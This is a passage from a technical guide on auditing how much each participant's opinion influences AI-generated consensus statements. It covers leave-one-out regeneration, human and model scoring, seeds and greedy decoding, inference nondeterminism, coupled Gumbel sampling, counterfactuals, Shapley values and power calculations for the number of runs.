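A participant can directly rate how well a statement reflects her view, but her ratings also vary. Bakker and colleagues had people rate every statement twice, in a new random order the second time, and kept only participants whose two sets of ratings met a weighted kappa threshold of 0.6. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when ratings are perfectly consistent. Of 1,687 participants in the evaluations, 1,164 (69%) met the threshold. Researchers studying a system can exclude participants with inconsistent ratings, but an auditor measuring one participant's influence has to use her ratings even if they are inconsistent.

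Time also limits how many statements she can rate. The 2022 team allowed about a minute per statement, so rating 20 from each arm would take her about 40 minutes, or 80 if she rated each one twice. She should see them in random order without knowing which arm they come from, since knowing that a statement was generated without her opinion could lower her rating.

What she rates also needs a precise definition. The scoring guide in *Agora* (2026), which presents a tool for teaching people to find consensus, separates a statement's quality from its popular support. Its example is "the wage should be fair", which may have high support but is too ambiguous to score well. Removing a participant with a specific demand could make a statement vaguer and so raise everyone's agreement, including hers. If agreement were the only measure, leaving her out would then appear to have improved the result.

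*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) shows how to collect judgements of representation on a large scale. The study gathered 3,000 opinions on ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. Five language models produced 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions, with three independent runs for each configuration. A new group of 4,500 people then judged the summaries, six people per summary. Each person first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how far the summary reflected their perspective. They also rated how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. In a second task, they compared it with another summary.

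The raters' own opinions had not gone into the summaries, so a high rating meant that other people had expressed a similar view, not that the rater had influenced the summary. A participant in a consensus group may likewise feel well represented by a statement to which she contributed nothing, and her average rating can be 6 out of 7 in both arms. To measure influence, an auditor has to look at the difference in average ratings between the arms rather than at their level.

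The study also tested whether models could replace human raters. General-purpose language models scored the same opinions and summaries as people, but the correlation with people's scores never exceeded 0.4. A small model trained on 3,600 of the human judgements averaged about 0.48. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the predictions account for only a quarter of the variance in the ratings. When an auditor compares arms, errors that raise all of a person's predicted ratings equally cancel out, but errors that depend on a statement's wording do not.

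The trained model was accurate enough to reveal a pattern across many people. On a question about tariffs, people who thought most Americans disagreed with them had predicted representation scores up to 0.08 lower than others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study also identified minority views automatically, as opinions with unusual content, and found gaps of about 0.03 to 0.04. As a control, it compared random groups of the same size with everyone else, and their scores differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. This control serves the same purpose as a same-input comparison.

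### When the scorer is the source of the difference

Language models are convenient for stance scores and similar judgements, but they can give different scores to texts with the same meaning. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) studies how to credit the sources behind an AI search engine's answers. In one example, two answers explained that the writer Connie May Fowler was a memoirist, named the same two memoirs and cited the same source. Human readers would consider them equivalent, but a language model judging their quality gave one 0.3 and the other 1.0 in all ten runs.

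This matters for leave-one-out regeneration because the answers came from different inputs. The system wrote the answer that scored 0.3 from four relevant sources, and the answer that scored 1.0 from the same kind of input plus one irrelevant source. Subtracting the scores would credit the irrelevant source with an influence of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The example comes from search, not a consensus system, but an auditor who regenerates a statement and has a model score it could make the same mistake.

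Scoring the same text again does not reveal the judge's bias toward certain wordings, since the judge gave each wording the same score every time. Scoring many regenerated statements helps if the bias is unrelated to the removal, because its effects then act as noise and average out. They do not average out if the removal changes the style. For example, a shorter prompt might lead to shorter statements, and a judge that gives longer statements higher scores would report an effect on stance when only the length had changed. The published-statement question has only one text to score, so a peculiarity in its wording directly affects the answer. A claim that people can check by reading is safer for that question.

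An auditor can test a scorer before any removal run. She writes several paraphrases of a statement, asks people to confirm that they mean the same thing, and runs the scorer on each one. The spread of the scores shows how much the scorer depends on wording, and comparing it with the spread between runs helps separate scoring noise from generation noise. She then inserts or deletes a "not" and checks that the score changes substantially in the right direction.

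Asking narrower questions may also make scores more stable. Patel and colleagues have their model split an answer into key points and judge how well each source supports each point, instead of repeatedly grading whole answers. They suggest that this makes the results more stable. For a consensus statement, this would mean asking separately whether it supports voting at 16, whether it recommends a trial first and whether it calls for civics teaching. Nobody appears to have tested whether this makes scores of consensus statements more reliable.

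### The 2022 exclusion experiment

Only one direct experiment on leaving people out of AI consensus statements bears closely on these audits, and it used human ratings. Bakker and colleagues tested whether participants liked their system's statements because they fitted the group, or only because they were pleasant and well written. In groups of five, the software silently built some statements from only three or four of the opinions. All five members rated every statement for agreement and quality on 7-point scales, without knowing whose opinions it had used.

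For each of these statements, the team subtracted the median agreement of the excluded participants from that of the included ones. The average difference was 0.47 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.73. The average difference in quality ratings was 0.10, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.25, which is compatible with no difference. The gap in agreement was significantly larger than the gap in quality (t = 2.94, p = 0.0036). Excluded participants found the statements about as well written as included participants did but agreed with them less. This is good evidence that the system used the particular opinions it received, but the model is from 2022, and newer systems could be more or less sensitive to those opinions.

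The result supports a claim about the system because it is an average over many statements. Each comparison is between different people, and an excluded participant may be a harsh rater or hold a view that no statement acceptable to the others could satisfy. When a statement was generated from four of the five opinions, the excluded side's "median" was one person's rating. If the choice of whom to exclude is unrelated to such traits, their effects average out over many groups, as does resampling noise.

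Sampling noise still affects the result for a single group. Suppose the true effect is 0.47 points for everyone, and single comparisons are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure). The excluded person would then agree with the statement more than the included people in about 38% of cases. An organiser who looked at one such case could easily conclude that leaving that person out had done them no harm, or had helped them.

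The 2022 experiment compared different people's reactions to the same statement, while leave-one-out regeneration compares different statements and keeps the person fixed. An advantage of comparing people on one statement is that if chance makes it unusually well written, everyone rates it higher and the difference between them hardly changes. But comparing people this way does not show how the statement would have changed if the excluded person had been included. If she shares her view with three others, she may agree with a statement that left her out as much as they do, and the difference will be zero. Regeneration can show what changes when her opinion is included, and repeated runs can show this for one person, though usually through a text measure instead of a whole group's reactions.

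### Fixing the measure before looking at results

An auditor who tries several measures and reports the most striking result will often report an effect that does not exist. With six independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Real measures overlap, which lowers this chance, but the auditor can also choose among many ways to define a claim or word a scoring prompt, which can raise it.

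Choosing the measure after reading only the full-input statements is also risky. Suppose a claim appears in half of all statements, whether or not the participant's opinion is included, but by chance appears in eight of the first ten full-input runs. An auditor who chooses to count that claim because it appeared so often will probably find it in about five of ten removal runs and report a drop that comes entirely from her choice. She can instead take the claim from the participant's written opinion. If she needs statements to test the scorer, she should generate separate ones and leave them out of the final comparison.

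The rule is to write down, before generating any statement that will count, which of the two questions the audit answers, one main outcome measure, the exact scoring instructions and model version, and the smallest change that matters (the size below which the auditor will treat a difference as unimportant). Other measures can follow if the report labels them as secondary. For the voting-age group, an invented entry might read:

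> For the distribution question, the main measure is the average stance score, which runs from 0 (keep the voting age at 18) to 100 (lower it to 16). A statement that takes no side scores 50, and we also count such statements separately. The smallest change that matters is 10 points in either direction. The secondary measure is the share of statements that recommend civics teaching before any change to the voting age, as the participant proposed.

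## Fixed seeds, greedy decoding and shared random numbers

Fixing the seed and using greedy decoding are the usual ways to try to avoid resampling noise by making the system repeatable, so that a full-input run and a removal run differ only in the missing opinion. Neither method shows how the system usually responds to an opinion, but using the same random draws on both sides of a comparison can reduce the number of runs needed.

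### What a fixed seed does

With the same prompt, model, software and hardware, the same seed should give the same statement. Recording the seed therefore lets someone else with access to the system rerun it and check that the published statement came from the recorded opinions.

Repeating a run with the same seed does not show whether its result is typical. In an earlier invented example, one run with a participant's opinion had a stance score of 52 and one run without it had a score of 37, although the averages were 40 and 46. If the organisers fix the seed, they will get 52 and 37 every time. They will still wrongly conclude that the opinion raises the score, and the repetition may make that conclusion look more trustworthy. To learn how typical the two scores are, they have to use other seeds. Twenty seeds give twenty draws, and they can reproduce each one later.

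An operator can try several seeds and choose one that gives the result they want. If a fifth of full-input runs produce a statement recommending a trial of voting at 16, an operator who tries ten seeds has an 89% chance of finding at least one such statement. The auditor should therefore write down the seeds before generating anything, and report the result for every one.

With a hosted model, the auditor depends on what the provider offers. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting for its chat models in 2023, it said it would try to make output repeatable but did not guarantee it. It also returned a code for the server configuration, so that users could notice changes to it. Not every provider has offered a seed, and such terms change, so the auditor should check the current documentation and keep a dated copy.

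### Greedy decoding measures a different system

Greedy decoding removes the random draws, but the participants received a statement from a system that samples, and the same opinion can affect greedy and sampled statements very differently.

Suppose each draft reaches a point where it must support or oppose a lower voting age. The probability of support is 51% with one participant's opinion and 49% without it. Every greedy draft would support the change with her opinion and oppose it without, so a greedy audit would report that she reversed the recommendation. Among sampled drafts, her opinion changes the share in favour by only two percentage points. Now suppose another participant's opinion raises the probability of support from 60% to 90%. Greedy drafts would support the change either way, so the audit would report that he had no influence, even though his opinion raises the share of sampled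 drafts in favour by 30 points.

Running the greedy system again does not correct either error, because it gives the same answer each time. Lowering the temperature, but not to zero, produces milder versions of both errors. At a temperature of 0.2, the first participant's effect grows from 2 points to 10 and the second's shrinks from 30 to 12.

With greedy decoding, as with sampling, a difference in one early token can change the rest of the text. The auditor then sees two quite different statements and has no spread of results to judge them against.

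### Why identical requests can differ at temperature zero

Many providers let users request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero. Even then, identical requests can give different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight giving it as "New York City".

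The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and a small change in a total can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

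Thinking Machines found that the order of addition changes from one request to the next because the batch size changes. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and its software divides up the additions differently for large and small batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's text can depend on how many other people are using the model. A common explanation is that many processors work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this is not what happens when a language model generates text, since the same batch gives the same results each time.

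The laboratory rewrote the relevant software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. This made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one graphics processor, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Hardware and number formats also affect the results of greedy decoding. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, the standard deviation was zero.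 The worst-affected models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so small differences have time to grow. For the two models that don't write these long chains, the standard deviation on the same problems was below 2 points.

In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the word "know" was more probable than "have" on one machine set-up (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was slightly more probable on another (46.65% to 46.64%). They recommend sampling several times and reporting the average with error bars, or using 32-bit numbers when doing only one greedy run. Sampling several times is better for a consensus audit because it keeps the system that the participants used.

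Numerical differences do not stop mattering when the temperature is above zero. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities over 50 runs with varying batches. The probabilities hardly changed when they were close to 0 or 1, but they changed noticeably in between. The reason lies in how a model converts raw scores into probabilities. With only two possible tokens, a small change d in the difference between their raw scores changes a probability p by about

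p × (1 − p) × d

If d is 0.04, a probability of 0.5 changes by one percentage point and a probability of 0.99 changes by 0.04 percentage points. The tests used small open models, one processor at a time and a single 16-bit format, so the size of the effect may differ in a large hosted system.

In an audit with repeated sampling, this numerical noise is probably a small part of resampling noise, and a same-input comparison already includes it. It matters more when an auditor needs two runs to match exactly. It can also bias a comparison if all the full-input generations run on a lightly loaded server and all the removal generations run on a busy one, which is another reason to alternate them.

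### Sharing random draws between two runs

With shared random numbers, the auditor keeps the sampling but uses the same random draws in a full-input run and a removal run, so that less of the difference between them is due to chance. The auditor still repeats the comparison many times, with fresh draws for each pair of runs.

The Gumbel-max method is a way to do this for text. It chooses each token in four steps:

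1. The model computes a probability for every token, after any adjustment for temperature or top-p.
2. The software draws a separate random number for every token from the Gumbel distribution. It can do so by taking a random number U between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log U).
3. It adds each token's random number to the logarithm of that token's probability.
4. It picks the token with the highest total.

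This procedure selects each token with exactly the probability that the model assigned to it, so it does not by itself change the system. It keeps the random numbers separate from the model's probabilities, so the auditor can save the random numbers from the full-input run and add them to the removal run's probabilities.

Suppose a draft has reached "We believe that the voting age should be", and three words can follow. With one participant's opinion included, "lowered" has a probability of 0.6, "kept" 0.3 and "reviewed" 0.1. Without it, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The table shows one invented set of shared random numbers.

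| Word | Shared random number | Total with her opinion | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowered | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.49 |
| kept | 0.70 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| reviewed | −0.40 | −2.70 | −2.70 |

The full-input run produces "lowered" and the removal run produces "kept". Such a split is fairly rare. If the random number for "kept" had been 0.30 instead of 0.70, both runs would have produced "lowered".

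With independent draws, the two runs choose the same word with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.43, so they differ 57% of the time. Most of that difference is luck, because her opinion moved only a tenth of the probability from one word to another. With shared Gumbel numbers, the chance that both runs choose word i is

1 / Σⱼ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ)

where p and q are the probabilities with and without her opinion, and the sum runs over all the words, including i. This gives 0.5 for "lowered", 0.3 for "kept" and 0.091 for "reviewed". The runs therefore agree 89% of the time and differ about 11% of the time. No method can get below 10%, since "lowered" has to appear in 60% of one arm and 50% of the other.

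An auditor can do this only by controlling how the software picks tokens, which usually requires an open model or the operator's help. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, call the method coupled generation and note that it takes no extra computing time. The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, already works in the Gumbel-max way, so in simple cases giving both runs the same seed is enough.

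A consensus system is more complicated. Suppose the software writes 16 drafts in turn from one sequence of random numbers, and the first draft has 120 tokens in the full-input run but 118 in the removal run. From the second draft onwards, the two runs use different parts of the sequence, so sharing it no longer helps. The auditor can prevent this by giving each token position in each draft its own seed, the same in both runs. If the system shuffles the opinions, the removal run should keep the same order with one opinion taken out. To check the setup, the auditor can run the full input twice with the same random numbers. If the two final statements are not identical, either the assignment of random numbers or the arithmetic differs between runs.

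### What happens after the texts diverge

The 11% chance of a split in the example applies to one word. If every token had that chance, two drafts would match for their first 20 tokens about one time in ten. Even with a 1% chance per token, only 22% of draft pairs would match for their first 150 tokens.

Sharing random numbers becomes less effective once two drafts differ, for two reasons. The model computes each later probability from the text so far, which is now different in each draft. Words may also no longer line up by position. If one draft has an extra word in its first sentence, the random numbers that helped to choose "trial" in one draft may help to choose "local" in the other.

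*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this. A model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who seeks a legendary island. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence, which should not have affected the plot, and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The next sentence and the start of the one after stayed the same, but then the plots diverged. Lyra ends up alone and full of regret, while Maeve is reunited with her lost love.

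Shared random numbers still helped on average. Across 4,000 regenerated texts, Chatzi and colleagues found that texts generated with shared numbers were closer in wording to the originals than texts generated with fresh ones. This held for two small models and with top-p sampling. However, they measured similarity of wording, and an auditor needs to know whether the stance scores or recommendations of the final statements are also related.

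The simulated election can weaken that relation further. Even when all 16 drafts match, the removal run has one fewer vote and may produce a different winner. The auditor should therefore measure the benefit of sharing random numbers by comparing the final statements.

### How many runs sharing can save

Let X be the outcome of a full-input run, such as its stance score, and Y the outcome of the removal run paired with it. The variance of their difference is

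Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when the two scores tend to be high together and low together, and zero when the runs are independent. If sharing random numbers makes the covariance positive, it reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance. The average difference stays the same because each arm still has its usual distribution.

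If both arms have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The number of pairs needed for a given precision is also proportional to 1 − ρ, so with a correlation of 0.6 the auditor needs 60% fewer pairs than with independent sampling. Suppose stance scores have a standard deviation of 15 in both arms (an invented figure). With 20 independent pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 4.7 points. With 20 pairs that share random numbers and a correlation of 0.6, it is 3.0 points, and the auditor would need 50 independent pairs to match that.

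The auditor gets this benefit only by analysing the differences within pairs. If she treats the two arms as unrelated samples, her calculated standard error will be too large. She won't know the correlation until she has run some pairs, and she should not assume that it is high. If it is zero, sharing random numbers does not make the estimate more precise, and a negative correlation would make it less precise.

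Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured how much sharing random numbers reduces the number of samples needed to compare language models on the same questions. For two small Llama models answering multiple-choice computer science questions, it gave the same precision with 40% fewer samples. For very similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it, the reduction was as large as 75%. For very different models, there was almost no correlation and so almost no reduction.

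These results are encouraging but come from a different task. An audit compares one model with itself on two prompts, which should help if the missing opinion is one of many and changes the probabilities only slightly. But the 40% figure comes from single-letter answers, which left no long text in which the pairs could diverge. The saving may be much smaller for a 150-token statement chosen from 16 drafts. Twenty trial pairs would give a rough estimate of the correlation for a particular system.

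Sharing is safe for a difference between averages, but it changes the meaning of some other measures. Suppose again that 60% of full-input statements and 40% of removal statements recommend a trial of voting at 16. With independent draws, only the full-input statement recommends the trial in 36% of pairs, and only the removal statement in 16%. With perfect sharing, these figures become 20% and 0%. The difference is 20 points both times, but the share of pairs that disagree falls from 52% to 20%. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that such changes can affect rankings. When another model judged answers to 500 questions, a Llama model and its compressed copy tied for first with independent draws, but the original alone came first with shared draws.

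The same applies to embedding distances. Paired statements are closer together than independent ones, so the auditor cannot correct their distance by subtracting the average distance between independent runs on the same input. Sharing draws in the same-input comparison would not help, because the two statements would be identical and their distance would be zero. Independent runs are simpler to use for distances.

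### A counterfactual for one published statement

Shared random numbers also seem to offer an answer to the published-statement question of what the group's one statement would have been without a given opinion. The auditor removes the opinion and regenerates the statement using the same random numbers as the original run. The result is a counterfactual in the strict sense: what would have happened in that particular case if one thing had been different.

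If nobody saved the original random numbers, the auditor can reconstruct plausible ones. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that goes through a text token by token and draws random numbers that would have made the model choose those tokens. Replaying them with a changed model gives one possible counterfactual text. Many sets of random numbers fit the same original text, so the full result is a range of counterfactual texts with different probabilities. In the three-word example, if the published word was "lowered", it would have stayed the same with 83% probability. To replay a whole consensus run, the auditor would also need the drafts that lost the simulated election.

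The main objection is that the answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into words. Another standard sampler lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws one random point and picks the word whose section contains it. This gives every word the right probability, whatever order the words are in. The next table shows the results of several ways of sharing random numbers for the same three words, with and without the participant's opinion.

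| How the two runs share their draws | Pairs that differ | Chance that a published "reviewed" stays without her opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 11% | 91% |
| Line, in the order lowered, kept, reviewed | 10% | 100% |
| Line, in the order kept, reviewed, lowered | 20% | 0% |
| No sharing | 57% | 10% |

All four methods produce the same word frequencies in each arm, so no number of ordinary runs can show which is right. Yet if a participant asks whether the published word "reviewed" depended on her, one method implies that it certainly did not and another that it certainly did. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can predict the same effect for every intervention and still imply different counterfactuals. They defend the Gumbel method mainly because it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice.

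A stronger defence rests on counterfactual stability, the principle that a chosen token should change only to one whose probability has risen relative to it. Chatzi and colleagues give an example with two tokens, A and B, in which the sampler picks A at a probability of 0.6. If a change to the prompt raises A's probability to 0.7 and lowers B's to 0.3, it would be odd to conclude that the sampler would have picked B. Gumbel-max sampling never produces that result, but independent draws often would.

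For a choice between two options, stability is enough to determine the probability that the outcome would have been different without her opinion. If her opinion raises the probability of recommending the trial from 40% to 60%, and the published statement recommends it, that probability is one in three. But a statement consists of many choices among thousands of tokens, and stability at each token does not guarantee stability for the recommendation as a whole. Even in the three-word example, stability does not determine a single answer, because the Gumbel method and both orders of the line satisfy it but give different answers.

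The 2022 consensus system used top-p, and according to Chatzi and colleagues, Gumbel-max sampling with top-p is not guaranteed to satisfy the stability principle. They also report other researchers' criticism that the principle suits only some applications and sometimes permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses reconstructed random numbers to rewrite a student's text so that it earns a different score but stays similar to the original. With an untrained model, replaying the numbers raised similarity from 0.31 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one set of summaries. But the prompts also contained the student's text, and the best versions of the system scaled the random numbers down to a tenth or less, which works like a very low temperature. The paper calls the Gumbel method "a modeling choice rather than a discovered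 structure". An auditor who shows a participant a counterfactual statement should likewise describe it as an illustration that depends on a chosen method, and should base the main finding on the two distributions.

### Rerunning only the vote

The auditor can learn something about influence without generating new text. If the operator saved the candidate statements and everyone's predicted scores, the auditor can remove one person's predicted vote and count again. The recount adds no randomness unless the software breaks ties at random.

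This measures the participant's influence on the choice among the drafts but misses her influence on their content. If several drafts propose a trial of voting at 16 because of her opinion, they stay in the election after her vote is removed, so she may appear to have had no effect even if she shaped every draft. The result also depends on which drafts happened to be available, so the auditor should recount the votes in many full-input runs, not only in the one that produced the published statement.

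Recounting and ordinary removal runs can together divide a removal effect into two parts. Suppose that stance scores average 40 with her opinion and 46 without it, as before, and that removing only her vote gives an average of 42. Removing her vote then accounts for two of the six points, and removing her paragraph from the drafting prompt accounts for the other four. The estimate of the vote's effect is usually precise because both counts use the same drafts.

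The division depends on the order of removal. If the auditor first generates drafts without the participant's paragraph but keeps her vote, the average might be 45, which would assign five points to the drafting and one to the vote. Both divisions are correct, but they describe different steps. The auditor should state which division the report uses, or report both.

### Scoring the published text

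A second way to avoid regeneration is to ask how probable the published wording was with and without the opinion. The auditor gives the writing model each prompt in turn and adds up the differences in the log probabilities of the published tokens:

L = Σₜ log [ P(token t | all opinions, earlier tokens) / P(token t | opinions without i, earlier tokens) ]

If L is 3, the model was about 20 times as likely to write exactly this text with participant i's opinion as without it. The calculation uses no random draws, although numerical differences can change the result slightly. It requires a model that returns probabilities for user-supplied text, which not every provider allows. If the system shuffles the opinions, the auditor should average the probability of the text over many orders before taking the logarithm.

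A participant can have a high score even if she didn't change the recommendation. Without her opinion, the model might have been just as likely to recommend voting at 16 in slightly different words. The score measures only how likely the model was to write one particular draft. It doesn't show what the model would have written instead, or how likely the draft was to win the simulated election.

The score has a bias similar to that of embedding distances. For drafts sampled with all the opinions, L is positive on average whenever removing an opinion changes the probabilities at all. In the three-word example, its average is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.4), or about 0.02. Over 150 tokens, tiny changes in style can add up to a large score for someone whose opinion didn't affect the recommendation.

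Top-p sampling can make the score infinite. If removing a participant's opinion pushes even one token of the published text outside the allowed set, the exact text has zero probability, even if a close paraphrase remains likely. The auditor could avoid this by using the probabilities before the top-p cut, but those describe a slightly different system. Scoring is most useful for finding the phrases in the published text that depend most on a participant's opinion. Repeated runs are needed to test whether the system would have made the same point in other words.

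### Saving one output for each set of opinions

Some methods of dividing influence among participants use many combinations of opinions, not only the full group and the group without one person. The best known, the Shapley value from game theory, averages how much a participant changes the outcome when she joins each possible subset of the others. Five participants form 32 subsets, counting the empty one. One attraction of the method is that the participants' values add up exactly to the difference between the outcome with everyone and the outcome with no one.

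Naudot and colleagues show that random generation breaks this property. The calculation uses the outcome for each subset several times, sometimes adding it and sometimes subtracting it. If the software generates a new text each time, these terms no longer cancel. Naudot and colleagues therefore cache one output for each subset and reuse it throughout, which makes the values add up again.

Caching makes the arithmetic consistent, but each saved output is still one random draw. Suppose there are two participants, Ana and Ben, and the statement's stance score is 50 with no opinions, 60 with only Ana's, 45 with only Ben's and 58 with both. Ana's Shapley value is the average of 60 − 50 and 58 − 45, which is 11.5. Ben's is the average of 45 − 50 and 58 − 60, which is −3.5. The two values add up to 8, the difference between 58 and 50.

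If the organisers instead save another run with both opinions that scores 66, Ana's value becomes 15.5 and Ben's 0.5. These again add up to the correct total, 16. But Ben now appears to have pushed the statement slightly towards a lower voting age instead of away from it, even though only the random outcome of one run has changed.

Leave-one-out regeneration gains even less from caching. Naudot and colleagues show that leave-one-out scores need not add up to the total even when the outputs are not random. If a recommendation appears only when two particular people both take part, removing either one eliminates it, so each receives full credit. Caching the average outcome of many runs for each set of opinions keeps the arithmetic consistent and also reduces sampling noise. With five participants and 20 runs per subset, the Shapley value would need 640 runs and leave-one-out regeneration would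 need 120.

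## How many regenerations to run and how to estimate the variance

The last example used 20 runs per set of opinions only as an illustration. The number an auditor needs depends on how much full-input statements vary on her outcome measure and on the smallest removal effect she wants to detect. She begins with a pilot, a small batch of full-input runs, to get a first estimate of the standard deviation. She calculates the number of runs from this estimate and the smallest effect she wants to detect. Then she does the main runs, mixing full-input and removal runs so that a change in the service affects both kinds.

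### What counts as one observation

Each whole run counts as one repetition. If a system writes 16 drafts per run, ten runs produce 160 drafts but only ten final statements. The drafts are also a poor guide to the final statements. In an earlier invented example, 5% of drafts recommended a trial of voting at 16, while 56% of final statements did.

Even if she wants to know only about drafts, the 160 scores may not be independent. If the software uses one order of opinions for a whole run, that order affects all 16 drafts. When N observations come in groups of m, and two observations from the same group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

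N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 160 drafts are worth 40, and a standard error that ignores the grouping is half as large as it should be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a real case from a reading test for language models that asks several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the grouping.

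Scoring the same statement several times does not create new observations. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) collected three sets of answers from each AI system and graded each set three times, but based its confidence intervals on the three sets, not the nine gradings. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, which scored 59.35%, the interval was ±1.11 percentage points. Treating the nine gradings as independent would have given about ±0.32.

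Treating pairs of runs as independent samples causes a similar error. Ten full-input runs and ten removal runs give 100 distances between the two sets, and each run appears in ten of them. If the embeddings are normally distributed and the removal has no effect, two squared distances that share a run have a correlation of 1/4. The average of the 100 squared distances is then about as precise as an average of 18 independent ones, and the average of the 45 among the full-input runs is as precise as an average of nine. Rauba and colleagues compare sets of pairwise similarities computed this way, so an auditor who follows their design should report the number of runs as the sample size.

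### The pilot

Suppose the stance scores from a pilot of 20 full-input runs have a standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores in this section's voting-age example are invented. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.076 to 0.146. If a pilot of ten runs gave the same standard deviation, the interval would be 0.069 to 0.183.

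This uncertainty matters because the number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. An auditor who plans for 80% power assuming a standard deviation of 0.10 will have only about 48% power if the true value is 0.146. A cautious auditor can multiply the estimate from a 20-run pilot by 1.18, which gives at least the true value in four pilots out of five.

The smallest change that matters should not depend on the pilot, because it reflects what is important to the participant or the organisers, however noisy the system is. If the pilot shows that detecting a change that small would require too many regenerations, the auditor can report the smallest change she can detect.

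She should also leave the pilot runs out of the main comparison. They all used the full input and were run earlier, so if the service changed afterward, including them would mean the change affected a larger share of the removal runs than of the full-input runs.

### The number of runs per arm

Miller gives a general formula for comparing two language models on a set of questions. For one group with fixed opinions, and with the same standard deviation σ in both arms, it reduces to

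K = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2σ² / δ²

K is the number of runs in each arm, and δ is the smallest change that matters. z₁ depends on the significance level, which is the chance of a false positive that the auditor accepts. It is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. z₂ depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80% power.

Suppose the smallest change that matters is 0.05. Then 2σ²/δ² is 2 × 0.01 / 0.0025 = 8, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85. The product is 62.8, so the auditor needs 63 runs per arm. If she tests all five participants, each test needs a stricter significance level, such as 1%, to limit false positives across the whole audit. This raises z₁ to 2.58 and the number of runs to 94 per arm.

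| Smallest change that matters | Runs per arm, 5% level | Runs per arm, 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 63 | 94 |
| 0.025 | 252 | 374 |

Halving the smallest change to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula uses a normal approximation. Using the t distribution instead, to account for estimating the standard deviation from the data, adds one or two runs per arm.

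An auditor with a fixed budget can turn the formula round:

δ = (z₁ + z₂) × σ × √(2/K)

With 20 runs per arm, she has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.089 at the 5% level. If she detects nothing, an effect of 0.05 is still quite possible. With three runs per arm, the number of seeds in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, she would be likely to detect only an effect well over two standard deviations.

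Yes-or-no measures often need more runs. If 60% of full-input statements and 40% of removal statements recommend a trial, the variance in each arm is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% level requires 95 runs per arm. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, uses a similar formula and offers simulation when observations are not independent.

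Having the participant rate the statements herself soon becomes impractical. An auditor might want to detect a change of 0.47 points in one person's ratings, the gap that Bakker and colleagues found between included and excluded participants. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point between runs (an invented figure), the auditor needs 72 statements per arm. At a minute each, the participant would spend almost two and a half hours rating all 144.

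### Whether to score each statement more than once

Part of the standard deviation may come from the scorer instead of the consensus system. A score can be written as the arm's average, plus a deviation that belongs to the statement, plus a deviation that belongs to that particular scoring. If the auditor does K runs and scores each statement m times, the variance of the arm's average score is

σ_g² / K + σ_s² / (K × m)

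where σ_g² is the generation variance and σ_s² the scoring variance. More runs reduce both terms, while more scorings reduce only the second.

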